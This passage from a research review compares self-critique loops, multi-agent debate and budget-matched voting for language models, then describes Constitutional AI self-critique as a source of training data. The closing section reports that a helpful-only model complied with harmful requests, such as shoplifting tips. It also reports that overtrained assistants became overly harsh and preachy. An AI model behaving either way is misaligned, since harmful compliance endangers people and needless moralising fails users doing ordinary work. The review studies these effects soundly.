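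They also count the questions on which at least one copy was right but the vote was wrong. This gap reached 32.3 percentage points for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where at least one copy was right on 53.0 percent of the problems but the vote was right on only 20.7 percent. Such losses also occur without debate, and on MMLU-Hard the gap was larger without peer input for all three models. For Qwen it was 21.0 points without peer input and 13.7 with it, and for Llama it was 41.7 and 24.3. Copies that work alone give more varied answers, so the right answer is more likely to appear among them but lose the vote.

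These results come from small models working without critics, personas or a leader, and two of the three models answered only 100 questions per test. Qwen 2.5 32B also did better on GSM-Hard without peer answers, scoring 63.0 percent compared with 58.6 percent with them. But Qwen3 8B, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 90 percent on MMLU-Hard with peer answers and 87 percent without, a difference of three questions. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral scored 62 percent on GSM-Hard with peer answers and 50 percent without, but did worse with them on MMLU-Hard. Different models may be able to correct each other because they make different mistakes, but one run on 100 questions is weak evidence for this.

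The condition without peer input also shows how much a model can gain from revision alone. On GSM-Hard, at least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right for only 39.7 percent of the problems, so choosing among them could not have scored higher. After two revisions without peers, the vote was right 61.0 percent of the time, which means the copies had found right answers that none of them had at first. But the first prompt had limited the working to four lines. A single copy with room to work carefully got 43.5 percent, compared with 25.6 percent under the original prompt, so revision partly made up for that limit.

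### Telling the reviser that an answer is wrong

A weak first prompt can make revision look more effective than it is. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found this problem in a Self-Refine experiment where the task was to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. When they repeated the experiment with these prompts, self-refinement raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the concepts from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they asked for all the concepts at the start, the first draft covered 81.8 percent, and self-refinement lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

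In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues varied one piece of information, whether the answer was right. Earlier studies had used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was correct. Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds, with and without the answer key.

| Test and model | First answer | Two rounds, with answer key | Two rounds, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
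| School mathematics, GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| Common sense, GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| Common sense, GPT-4 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key improves the results even if the criticism is worthless. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that knows its answer is wrong can guess among the other four. Two such guesses would correct half of GPT-3.5's mistakes and raise its score from 75.8 to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 percent it reached with criticism. This gain comes almost entirely from using the answer key to select correct answers.

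GPT-3.5's accuracy collapsed without the answer key partly because the prompt asked it to find problems with its answer. In a multiple-choice test with several plausible options, this encourages the model to switch. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4 Turbo, including one that said the answer might be correct or incorrect. After two rounds, its accuracy had fallen by 0.5 to 1.5 points in mathematics and 0.5 to 3 points in common sense, on 200 questions each. The largest drop amounts to six questions, so it is safer to conclude that self-correction didn't help this model than that it did harm.

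### Telling the reviser what is missing

These models are now old, and most users ask for something longer than a number or a letter. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models, including the leading ones of that year, on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, from bar-exam essays to mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 answers yes to all of them. The models could revise their answers up to four times. In self-refinement, they received no feedback and could stop when they were satisfied. In guided refinement, the feedback after each attempt listed the requirements the answer had failed to meet.

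| Model | First answer | Self-refinement | Guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

An answer passes only if it meets every requirement. A model that met each of ten requirements 88 percent of the time, independently, would pass only 28 percent of answers, so scores near 30 percent don't mean that most of an answer was bad. Still, the strongest models had plenty to fix and fixed very little of it without help. Law was a partial exception, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have stopped checking for problems, because it wrote about 70 percent fewer reasoning tokens in its revisions than in its first answer and mostly confirmed what it had already written.

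Most of the difficulty lay in knowing what to fix. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without marking the items it had missed, its score reached 75.8 percent, closing 45 of the 63 percentage points between self-refinement and guided refinement. In another test, models received feedback on only half of the requirements. They generally met those but still struggled with the other half.

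Guided refinement is a generous test because the feedback comes from the checklist used for scoring. Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a requirement can reveal part of the answer. They also never put the checklist in the first prompt, and a model that knew the requirements from the start might not have needed to revise, as with the missing concepts in Self-Refine. The experiment shows that these models can use accurate feedback, but not how often a model acting as critic could supply it.

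*CriticGen* has a similar circularity. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write criteria specific to each answer and then revise the answer to meet them. GPT-5 rated 73 percent of the revisions better than the original and 7 percent worse. But GPT-5 had also produced the training examples, and it scored each revision only on the criterion it was meant to satisfy. A revision that made the explanation clearer but less accurate could therefore still count as better.

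Without outside information, models may mostly improve the surface of a text. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation by nine models, in which refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less for faithfulness to the original. The revisions also moved towards the reviser's own writing habits, regardless of what was wrong with the draft. The gain of about one point on WritingBench from revision without feedback could come from similar changes. Chen and colleagues also report that almost all new systems in 2026 base their criticism on something outside the model, such as a program's output or a retrieved document.

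### Criticism before and after the evidence

The information available to a critic also depends on when it reads the work. Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026), in *HeurekaBench*, tested this with an AI agent that answers research questions in cell biology by writing and running code on experimental data. They placed a critic either after the agent's first plan, when it had not yet analysed anything, or just before it submitted its answer. GPT-4o scored the answers to 50 questions from 1 to 5 against published findings. The figures are averages of three runs.

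| Model | No critic | Critic after the plan | Critic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 both performed worse when their plans were critiqued. A critique at that stage can only be based on what a good analysis usually looks like, and it may steer the agent away from a plan that would have worked. A critique at the end can address what the analysis found and what it left out. This later critique improved GPT-OSS-120B's results, but it also sent the agent back for more work. No control had the agent do the same extra work without a critique, so the extra work alone may explain the gain. For Qwen3, the later critique slightly lowered the average.

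Panigrahi and colleagues found that, in one run, the late critic raised the scores of Qwen3's weakest answers from 1.20 to 1.48 and lowered those of its middling answers from 2.66 to 2.09. This fits the argument that criticism helps bad drafts and can harm good ones. Chance would produce the same pattern, because answers that score unusually low or high by luck tend to score closer to the average on a second run. With GPT-OSS-120B, however, the weak answers' scores rose by 0.59 and the better answers' scores did not fall, which chance alone would not explain.

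### How much of a gain belongs to the criticism

The WritingBench experiment allows a rough division. Revision without feedback gained 0.97 points, so whatever a critic adds beyond that is the criticism's share.

| Critic | Total gain | Gain beyond revision alone | Share due to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 120B | 1.49 | 0.52 | 35% |
| Trained to write good-looking critiques | 1.90 | 0.93 | 49% |
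| Trained on whether the revision was better | 2.11 | 1.14 | 54% |
| Trained on the whole revision process | 2.78 | 1.81 | 65% |

The subtraction assumes that a reviser with a critique still makes all the improvements it would have made alone. It seems not to, because the mismatched critiques cut the gain to 0.55 points. Measured from that lower baseline, the best critic's content accounts for 80 percent of its gain. That content was advice about the particular draft, and better instructions in the first prompt probably couldn't have replaced much of it, since general advice added only 0.04 points to revision without feedback.

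CritiCS and MARS use prompted critics without this training, so the result for the untrained critic is the closest evidence on loops like theirs. With that critic, about two-thirds of the gain came from asking the model to write the text again. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment used a single critic, a single round and a small reviser.

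## Equal-budget comparisons on tasks with checkable answers

Equal-budget controls are easiest to run on questions with checkable answers, because a vote among independent answers needs no judge and a computer can mark the result. Drafting an answer and then criticising and rewriting it three times takes seven model calls. Mirzaei argues in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) that the natural control for this is a vote among seven independent answers.

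### Counting calls and counting tokens

Two methods can have equal budgets by one measure and very unequal ones by another. Take one round of a loop with three critics, a leader and a reviser. Suppose the request has 100 tokens, the draft and the revision have 1,000 each, each criticism has 200 and the leader's choice has 50. The loop makes six calls, the same number as six independent drafts. It writes 2,650 tokens, as many as 2.65 drafts. But the critics, the leader and the reviser all read the draft, so the loop also reads 6,400 tokens. Counting both reading and writing, it uses as many tokens as 8.2 drafts.

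In a debate, the copies read even more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers would use as many tokens as a debate:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*,

where *K* is the number of copies, *T* is the number of rounds, and *r* is the share of tokens in a single call that the model writes rather than reads. The formula assumes that each copy reads the others' answers from the previous round only. With three copies, three rounds and *r* = 0.75, a debate makes nine calls but costs as much as 18 independent answers. With five copies it makes 15 calls and costs as much as 45.

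The budgets often do not need to match exactly. If a vote with a smaller budget does as well as a debate, the debate has no advantage at equal budgets. But a comparison can show that a debate helps only if the vote had at least as large a budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a system of several communicating copies of a model had beaten a single answer. In 53 of these, it did not beat a set of independent answers. Eight of the studies had sampled or budget-matched baselines, and in all eight the baseline did better on average, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. The smallest gap comes from *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), which gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens. Without a version in which a single model refined its own work, that gap becomes a 0.2-point lead for the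 multi-agent systems. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so the collection doesn't show how often such systems fail in general.

### Peer debate against nine votes

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, using 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In the debate, three copies of a model each answered the question and revised its answer twice before voting. The control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. Each task had 100 questions, and the table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

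| Task | One copy | Debate | Nine votes | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 |

Debate and voting each beat a single copy of the model by 4 points. The only clear difference between them was on common-sense tasks, where voting won by 2.3 points. Debate generated about as many tokens as the nine voters (1.06 times), but it used 3.4 times as many when input tokens are included.

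The measured gain over a single copy may be overstated in both cases. The protocol has a single copy double-check its answer, and Llama 3.2 3B scored 17 percent on the academic questions, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Problems like this don't affect the comparison between debate and voting.

Debate corrected mistakes more often than it introduced them. Copies switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 percent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 percent, whereas the martingale theorem predicts equal rates. But debate also made the copies more alike, which weakens the final vote. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test on difficult academic questions, five debating copies of Llama 3.1 8B all agreed on a wrong answer 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent answers. The debate scored 56.7 percent on a budget equal to about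 22 independent answers, while a vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1 percent.

Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, the vote was right 84.6 percent of the time before any exchange and 87.2 percent after one. Accuracy stayed between 87.0 and 87.5 percent over three further exchanges.

A technical fault almost led Ferreira and colleagues to a harsher conclusion about debate. Five models that reason at length produced such long transcripts that they had no room left to answer, and the scoring counted their empty replies as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points, but the gap fell to 0.06 points after the affected cases were rerun with more room.

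Debate should help more when the copies have different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by dividing the evidence for each question among five copies. Debate was right 18.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for a vote with nearly the same budget. But guessing would have scored 25 percent, and copies that read messages about unrelated questions scored 24.8 percent. A single copy with all the evidence scored 92.5 percent. The debaters rarely shared all the information they had, so debate's advantage over voting isn't good evidence that they pooled it.

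### A debate with a moderator

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) uses a form of debate that is closer to a critique loop. Two copies of a model answer, criticise each other and revise, and a moderator gives the verdict. The debate, a single answer and a vote among three answers each had a limit of 960 generated tokens per question. MuSiQue contains questions that require combining facts from several passages.

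| Task and model | One answer | Three votes | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| School mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| School mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate came first only for Llama on MuSiQue, where the budgets were only nominally equal. A typical debate produced 518 tokens, while the three voters produced 26 in total. At Amazon's prices, debate cost 2.4 times as much as voting. Voting can also be a poor control if researchers set it up badly. Ministral's mathematics score fell 16 points with voting, probably because the sampling temperature was too high for its arithmetic.

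On the 300 MuSiQue questions, Llama's debate corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers and replaced 37 of its right answers with wrong ones. On the 74 questions where the three voters all disagreed, it made 16 corrections and introduced only 2 errors. On the other 226, it made 31 corrections and introduced 35 errors. Ministral's results show the same pattern, though less strongly. This supports using criticism only when the model is uncertain, but doing so would miss most of the useful corrections, since 31 of the 47 came on questions where at least two voters agreed.

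### What personas cost

Ferreira and colleagues also gave the debaters personas from a pool of 50, including a pirate captain, an industrial safety inspector and a Zen master. For each model, they measured how far apart any three personas were in the model's internal representation, then tested 11 teams ranging from the most alike to the most different.

Teams with near-identical personas did worst, scoring 4.3 points lower than debate without personas on school mathematics, 4.2 lower on academic questions and 7.3 lower on common sense. Accuracy stayed level or rose slightly as the personas became more varied, but even the most varied teams usually did worse than teams without personas. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing a role uses capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. Near-identical roles would do the most damage because they push every copy of the model towards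 the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove.

Stronger models lost less accuracy. With Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the pool, the varied persona team scored 87 percent on academic questions and 91 percent on common sense, compared with 83 and 89 percent for nine votes. This result covers only one model and 100 questions per task, but it suggests the loss may disappear in larger models.

These results are evidence against assuming that personas add variety without drawbacks, but they apply only partly to loops like CritiCS. The debaters had to answer the question in character, while critics only give advice, and CritiCS chooses their personas to suit the story. A persona that does poorly at arithmetic, such as a pirate captain, may still give useful feedback on a story about a sea voyage.

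Using different models instead of different personas didn't give debate an advantage either. Across 80 teams of three models, debate was right 88.4 percent of the time, while a vote among nine answers from the same three models was right 89.4 percent of the time. Debate did better than voting for teams of three strong models (93.7 against 93.2 percent) and for one kind of five-member team on academic questions (by 2.8 points), but with so many comparisons, a few results like these could be chance. Mixing models was still worthwhile because weak and middling teams sometimes beat their best member by more than ten points, though this happened more often with voting than with debate.

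### Self-criticism against more attempts

Mirzaei tested critique loops and debate on 150 school and 150 competition mathematics problems, using Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each method was compared with voting that used the same number of tokens, counting those used for criticism. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. With the 7B model, Self-Refine scored 88.7 percent on the school problems and 66.7 percent on the competition problems, compared with 92.3 and 73.0 percent for voting.

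Self-Refine also failed to improve on its starting point, a single answer generated without random sampling. In five of the six combinations of model and test, its accuracy was exactly the same, although it used about five or six times as many tokens. In the sixth, accuracy fell from 61.3 to 58.7 percent. Where accuracy did not change, either the rewrites rarely changed an answer or they corrected as many answers as they made wrong.

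A model that decides when to criticise itself may never do so. Reflexion, another self-correction method, retries only if the model labels its answer wrong, and the 1.5B model labelled all 300 of its answers correct. When Mirzaei forced the retries, accuracy at all three model sizes was lower than that of a vote with the same budget.

Models trained to reason at length don't seem to reverse this result. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that voting over independent answers did better than successive attempts on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. Among the successive attempts, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found, so the request for criticism seems to have added nothing useful.

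A reliable outside check helps independent attempts as well as revisions. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026), models rewrite formal descriptions of combinatorial problems so that a solver program does better on them. A single attempt improved 64 problem instances. The best of five independent attempts improved 101. An agent that diagnosed and repaired its attempts improved 102.8 on average, validating the same number of candidates as the five attempts and using the same tools to choose among them. The 1.8 difference is well within the variation between the agent's runs, so nearly all the gain over a single attempt came from having more candidates.

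### Five roles, two calls and a forced rewrite

*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026) compares two ways of using Qwen 2.5 7B. One is a chain of five roles, in which separate copies of the model restate the problem, plan, solve it, check the solution and give the final answer. The other uses one call to write a draft and a second to check it.

On school mathematics, the five-role chain scored 82.0 percent, while the two calls scored 86.2 percent and used about one-seventh as many tokens. How the roles communicated mattered more than how many there were. When they had to exchange messages in JSON, a structured data format, the small model often produced broken messages and the chain scored only 45.0 percent.

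The draft alone was right 85.4 percent of the time, and checking it with a second call raised that to 86.2 percent. The final score was 11.2 points above a separate baseline, a single call with a different prompt, which scored 75.0 percent. Of those points, 10.4 came before any checking. One call with a good prompt would also have beaten the five roles.

The same check did great damage on a test of short programs. The fix and break rates show how.

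| Task and checking prompt | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 5 of 73 (6.8%) | 1 of 427 (0.2%) | 85.4% | 86.2% |
| Code, must present a final function | 4 of 8 (50%) | 51 of 156 (32.7%) | 95.1% | 66.5% |
| Code, without that instruction | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 156 (0%) | 95.1% | 96.3% |

With a fix rate of 0.5 and a break rate of 0.327, the formula from the formal arguments gives

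0.951 × (1 − 0.327) + 0.049 × 0.5 = 0.665.

At these rates, the check would lower accuracy whenever more than about 60 percent of drafts were right. It fixed a larger share of wrong programs than of wrong sums, but only eight programs were wrong to begin with, and it could break any of the 156 that were right.

Prajapati and Mohite trace the damage to an instruction that the checker always present the final function, which led the model to rewrite working programs. Without that instruction, the check broke no working programs. They advise using self-refinement when a model's accuracy is below 85 percent and avoiding it above 90, but their results don't support a fixed threshold. Accuracy started at 95.1 percent under both code prompts, and one prompt greatly lowered it while the other slightly raised it. A critique loop that requires its leader to adopt a suggestion runs the same risk of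 damaging correct answers.

This experiment has no voting control. But with only two calls, a vote has no majority when the answers differ, so a cautious check is a reasonable use of the second call.

### Results in favour of criticism

Many independent answers repeat the same few ideas. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) grouped solutions to competition problems by similarity. Sets of two solutions contained about 1.2 distinct approaches on average, and sets of 32 contained only about 2.5. If the right approach is missing, revising an answer might introduce it, but adding more votes won't.

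The method starts with eight answers and puts each through four rounds in which the model continues, criticises and corrects its reasoning. It then takes a vote among the revised answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen 2.5 1.5B reached 58.0 percent accuracy with this method, compared with 29.4 percent for a vote among eight unrevised answers.

The budgets in this comparison are far from equal, since the method makes 104 calls and the vote makes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of initial answers, not the amount of computing. The vote may also have been unusually weak. Mirzaei scored 58.0 percent on 150 problems from the same set with a vote over eight answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. Bilal and colleagues may have used the version not trained to follow instructions, in which case much of the gain could come from repairing badly presented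 or unfinished solutions.

To isolate the criticism, they removed it and let the model correct its reasoning without any. The table gives accuracy for two models.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, without | With criticism | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without | With criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| AMC | 65.0 | 67.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.9 | 47.2 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
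| MATH500 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 55.6 | 58.0 |

Criticism raised accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons and did not change it in the tenth. Some of the gains are tiny (each AIME test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points), but nine gains and no losses would be unlikely if criticism did nothing. Some of the benefit may come from the extra model calls, since the version with criticism makes 104 and the version without it makes 72. On MATH500, the smaller model reached 55.6 percent without criticism, so criticism accounts for at most 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained over the vote.

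A stronger result comes from a task where the output is a written review. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EquiReview-R, which revises an AI-written list of objections to a research paper. It looks in the paper for evidence for and against each objection, then keeps, narrows, merges or removes the objection. It then searches for problems the list missed. The control used the same amount of computing to repeat the original search for objections. Zhang and colleagues ran both on 271 papers they had not used in development.

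| Measure | Original system | Control with equal computing | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per paper | 8.0 | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Objections in the review | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Reviews with a major unsound objection | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Reviews that miss a major problem | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Share of known problems covered | 95.4% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

Extra computing without revision made the reviews longer but no sounder. A shorter list has fewer chances to contain an unsound objection, so length alone could explain much of the difference between EquiReview-R and the control. If every objection carried the same independent risk, cutting the control's list from 21.9 to 12.9 objections would lower its share of reviews with an unsound objection from 17.3 percent to about 10.6. But cutting at random would also have lost many valid objections, and EquiReview-R covered almost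 as many known problems as the control, so its revision evidently kept most of the valid ones.

However, the control had no selection step. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that generated several reviews and kept the recurring objections, which would be the closest equivalent to a vote. All three judges were also GPT-5.6 models, and the two that judged every item agreed only moderately on which objections were major (0.52, compared with 0.74 on whether an objection was valid). Still, the result fits the view that criticism works best when it can be checked against evidence, since each objection had to hold up when checked against the paper.

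### Frontier models and full critique loops

Most of these tests use small open models, partly because the strongest models make few mistakes on standard questions, so there is little to correct. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an equal-budget test of critique loops on that year's leading models.

The closest comparison is *WybeCoder* (2026), which ran GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. It examines how best to divide a fixed number of calls between new attempts and further work on an existing one. For an agent working alone, starting a second attempt became the better choice after 22 calls. For a system of several agents that share their progress, continuing with one attempt remained worthwhile up to 1,200 calls. Sharing work can therefore help a great deal when a task divides into parts and a proof checker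 can confirm each success, but neither condition holds for critiquing a short story.

No one seems to have tested a full loop, with several critics, a leader and a reviser, against independent drafts produced on the same budget. Existing experiments cover only parts of it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a system in which a model reads several answers and combines them into a new one, somewhat as a leader merges suggestions. It scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens. The test used a single 8B model, and stronger models could change the result in either direction. They should raise fewer false alarms as critics, but they also write fewer wrong drafts for critics to fix.

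### From votes to prose

A vote can't settle which of several stories is best, so someone has to choose among the drafts, and a model may choose badly.

In Mirzaei's experiment, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the final answer was either the one it picked as best or the most common one. The table also includes results for a single sampled answer and for Self-Refine, which used 60 to 80 percent as many tokens as writing eight answers and having the model pick one.

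| Model and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Model picks from eight | Most common of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school | 70.1 | 72.0 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B, competition | 44.1 | 47.3 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B, school | 84.4 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3B, competition | 55.7 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B, school | 90.1 | 88.7 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B, competition | 67.9 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

Voting over the answers beat having the model choose one in every comparison, by up to 17 points. On competition problems, the 3B model's choices were worse than random, and the 1.5B model chose the first answer about three-quarters of the time. The case against Self-Refine is much weaker if voting is excluded. Self-Refine beat the model's choice in three of the six comparisons, all with the smaller models, and lost the other three. With the 7B model, choosing an answer beat Self-Refine on both tests and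 did almost as well as voting.

A refinement loop that does worse than voting on mathematics might still do better than choosing among drafts of a story, at least if the model is a poor judge of drafts. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, in which self-refinement and the best of five drafts came out about equal on general creative writing. A revision can also improve one scene of a story and leave the rest alone, whereas the answer to a sum is either right or wrong.

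Ferreira and colleagues' fifth task, writing short biographies of computer scientists, is hard to use as evidence about prose. Among the claims that judges could check, 55.6 percent were accurate after debate, compared with 64.6 percent of those pooled from nine independent biographies. Nobody chose the best of the nine or combined them into one, so the second figure doesn't measure the accuracy of a biography that a reader would receive.

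For free-form text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a control in which the model writes several independent drafts, then one call reads them all and selects or combines them. Reading the drafts uses part of the budget. The 9,050 tokens used in the example of the three-critic loop would cover four drafts of 1,000 tokens and a call to choose among them, rather than the eight drafts that a simple token count suggests.

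## Constitutional self-critique as a source of training data

Constitutional self-critique does its extra computation during training, so the model can answer later requests without a critic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that refuses harmful requests and explains why.

Earlier training of this kind relied on tens of thousands of human judgements. Bai and colleagues replaced the judgements about harm with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples. They still used human judgements about helpfulness.

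### How revisions become training data

The first stage starts from a model trained only to be helpful, which often goes along with harmful requests.

1. The model answers a request written to provoke a harmful answer.
2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle consists of a request for criticism and a matching request for revision.
3. The model criticises its answer as the first request asks, then rewrites it as the second asks.
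4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new draw each time, until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model on the revisions, which means that they continue its training on this smaller set of texts.

Many of the principles concern harm in general, while others cover a specific matter, such as sexism, crime or suitability for young children. Bai and colleagues ran the procedure on 182,831 requests and obtained about 731,000 revisions. People had written about 42,000 of the requests, and a model had written the rest. To keep the assistant useful, they added about 271,000 uncriticised answers to ordinary requests.

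The second stage compares answers instead of revising them. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same harmful request, and a feedback model assigns each a probability of being the one that better fits a given principle. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the training label is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75 in favour of the first answer. The researchers train a preference model on these labels and on human choices about helpfulness, so that it can score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant, by trial and error, towards answers that score highly.

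### One request through four rounds

In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model's draft gives tips. The model's first critique is that these tips are practical help with a crime. The first revision advises against stealing and suggests food banks and assistance programmes for someone who can't afford groceries.

The other three rounds add little. The second critique describes the answer as perfect, and the rewrite barely changes the wording. The third faults the answer for not mentioning that theft is illegal, although it already does. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because that round drew the principle about children, and the last revision removes the mention of the law that the third critique called for. In other samples, Bai and colleagues also found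 that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later revisions was harder to see.

### What the criticism added

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with a preference model trained on human choices. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. They caution that such scores become less reliable at high values, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

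*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* also tested having the model rewrite its answer without criticizing it first. Revisions by small models generally scored better with criticism, while for large models criticism had only a slight, barely noticeable advantage. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts, so the accuracy of its critiques can't explain much of the improvement.

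Rewriting directly, without a critique, probably loses so little because the revision request already describes what to remove, whereas the model that wrote the draft had no instruction to avoid harm. Similarly, in the Self-Refine task with required concepts, only the feedback step checked that all of them were included. A useful control would put the principle in the first prompt as well. Bai and colleagues kept the critique anyway because it may make the model's reasoning easier to follow and help the model find subtler harms.

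Adding principles to the constitution did not significantly affect the harmlessness score. Bai and colleagues expected more principles to make the revisions more varied, which would give the model more kinds of answer to learn from in the second stage. They report this greater variety in one place but write elsewhere that they had not studied it quantitatively.

For the final test, crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better reply at each step, making 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness. They judged the model trained only on revisions to be less harmful than one trained on human feedback about helpfulness alone, but more harmful than one whose human feedback also covered harm. The constitutional models became less harmful than both only after the second stage, which uses AI feedback comparing answers. But every run with AI feedback started from the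 model trained on revisions, so the results don't show what the second stage could do alone.

Part of the lead also comes from a change in instructions. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer a refusal that gave reasons to an evasive one when both were harmless, whereas the model trained on human feedback about harm had learned from older judgements that probably rewarded evasion.

### Differences from critics with a leader

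In CritiCS, three critics read the same plan and a leader picks one suggestion. Constitutional AI instead draws a principle at random for each critique, and the model rewrites its answer whether or not the critique is good. Each request gets four draws, so most of the 16 principles go unused on it. If only one principle covers a certain fault, the chance that it is drawn is 1 − (15/16)<sup>4</sup>, or 23 percent. That would be a poor check on a single text, but each principle comes up about 46,000 times across the training set, which gives the model many chances to learn from it.

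The lack of a leader also matters less here because a critic's false alarms do the most damage when most drafts are already good, and Bai and colleagues ran the loop on requests chosen to produce bad drafts. They left answers to ordinary requests unrevised.

Constitutional self-critique also differs from CritiCS in when it uses compute. Producing one draft, four critiques and four revisions for each of 182,831 requests takes about 1.6 million generations, as many calls as CritiCS would need for some 97,000 story plans. The trained model can then answer any number of requests without further criticism. But it has learned a general habit, which could not have supplied a suggestion as specific as turning Aimee Kincaid's loneliness into a character in her story.

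The model can also learn bad habits from the revisions. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a large training set, but the model learns any mistake that recurs. Reinforcement learning can exaggerate these habits. When Bai and colleagues trained too long in the second stage, the assistant became overly harsh or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. They reduced such problems by rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers. They also capped the feedback model's confidence at 60 percent when it reasoned before choosing, since it otherwise gave probabilities near 0 or 1.

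### The method in 2025 and 2026

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, on about 10,000 revised conversations and 5,000 comparisons. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 percent. The average score for conversational helpfulness fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, mostly because replies to follow-up questions got worse.

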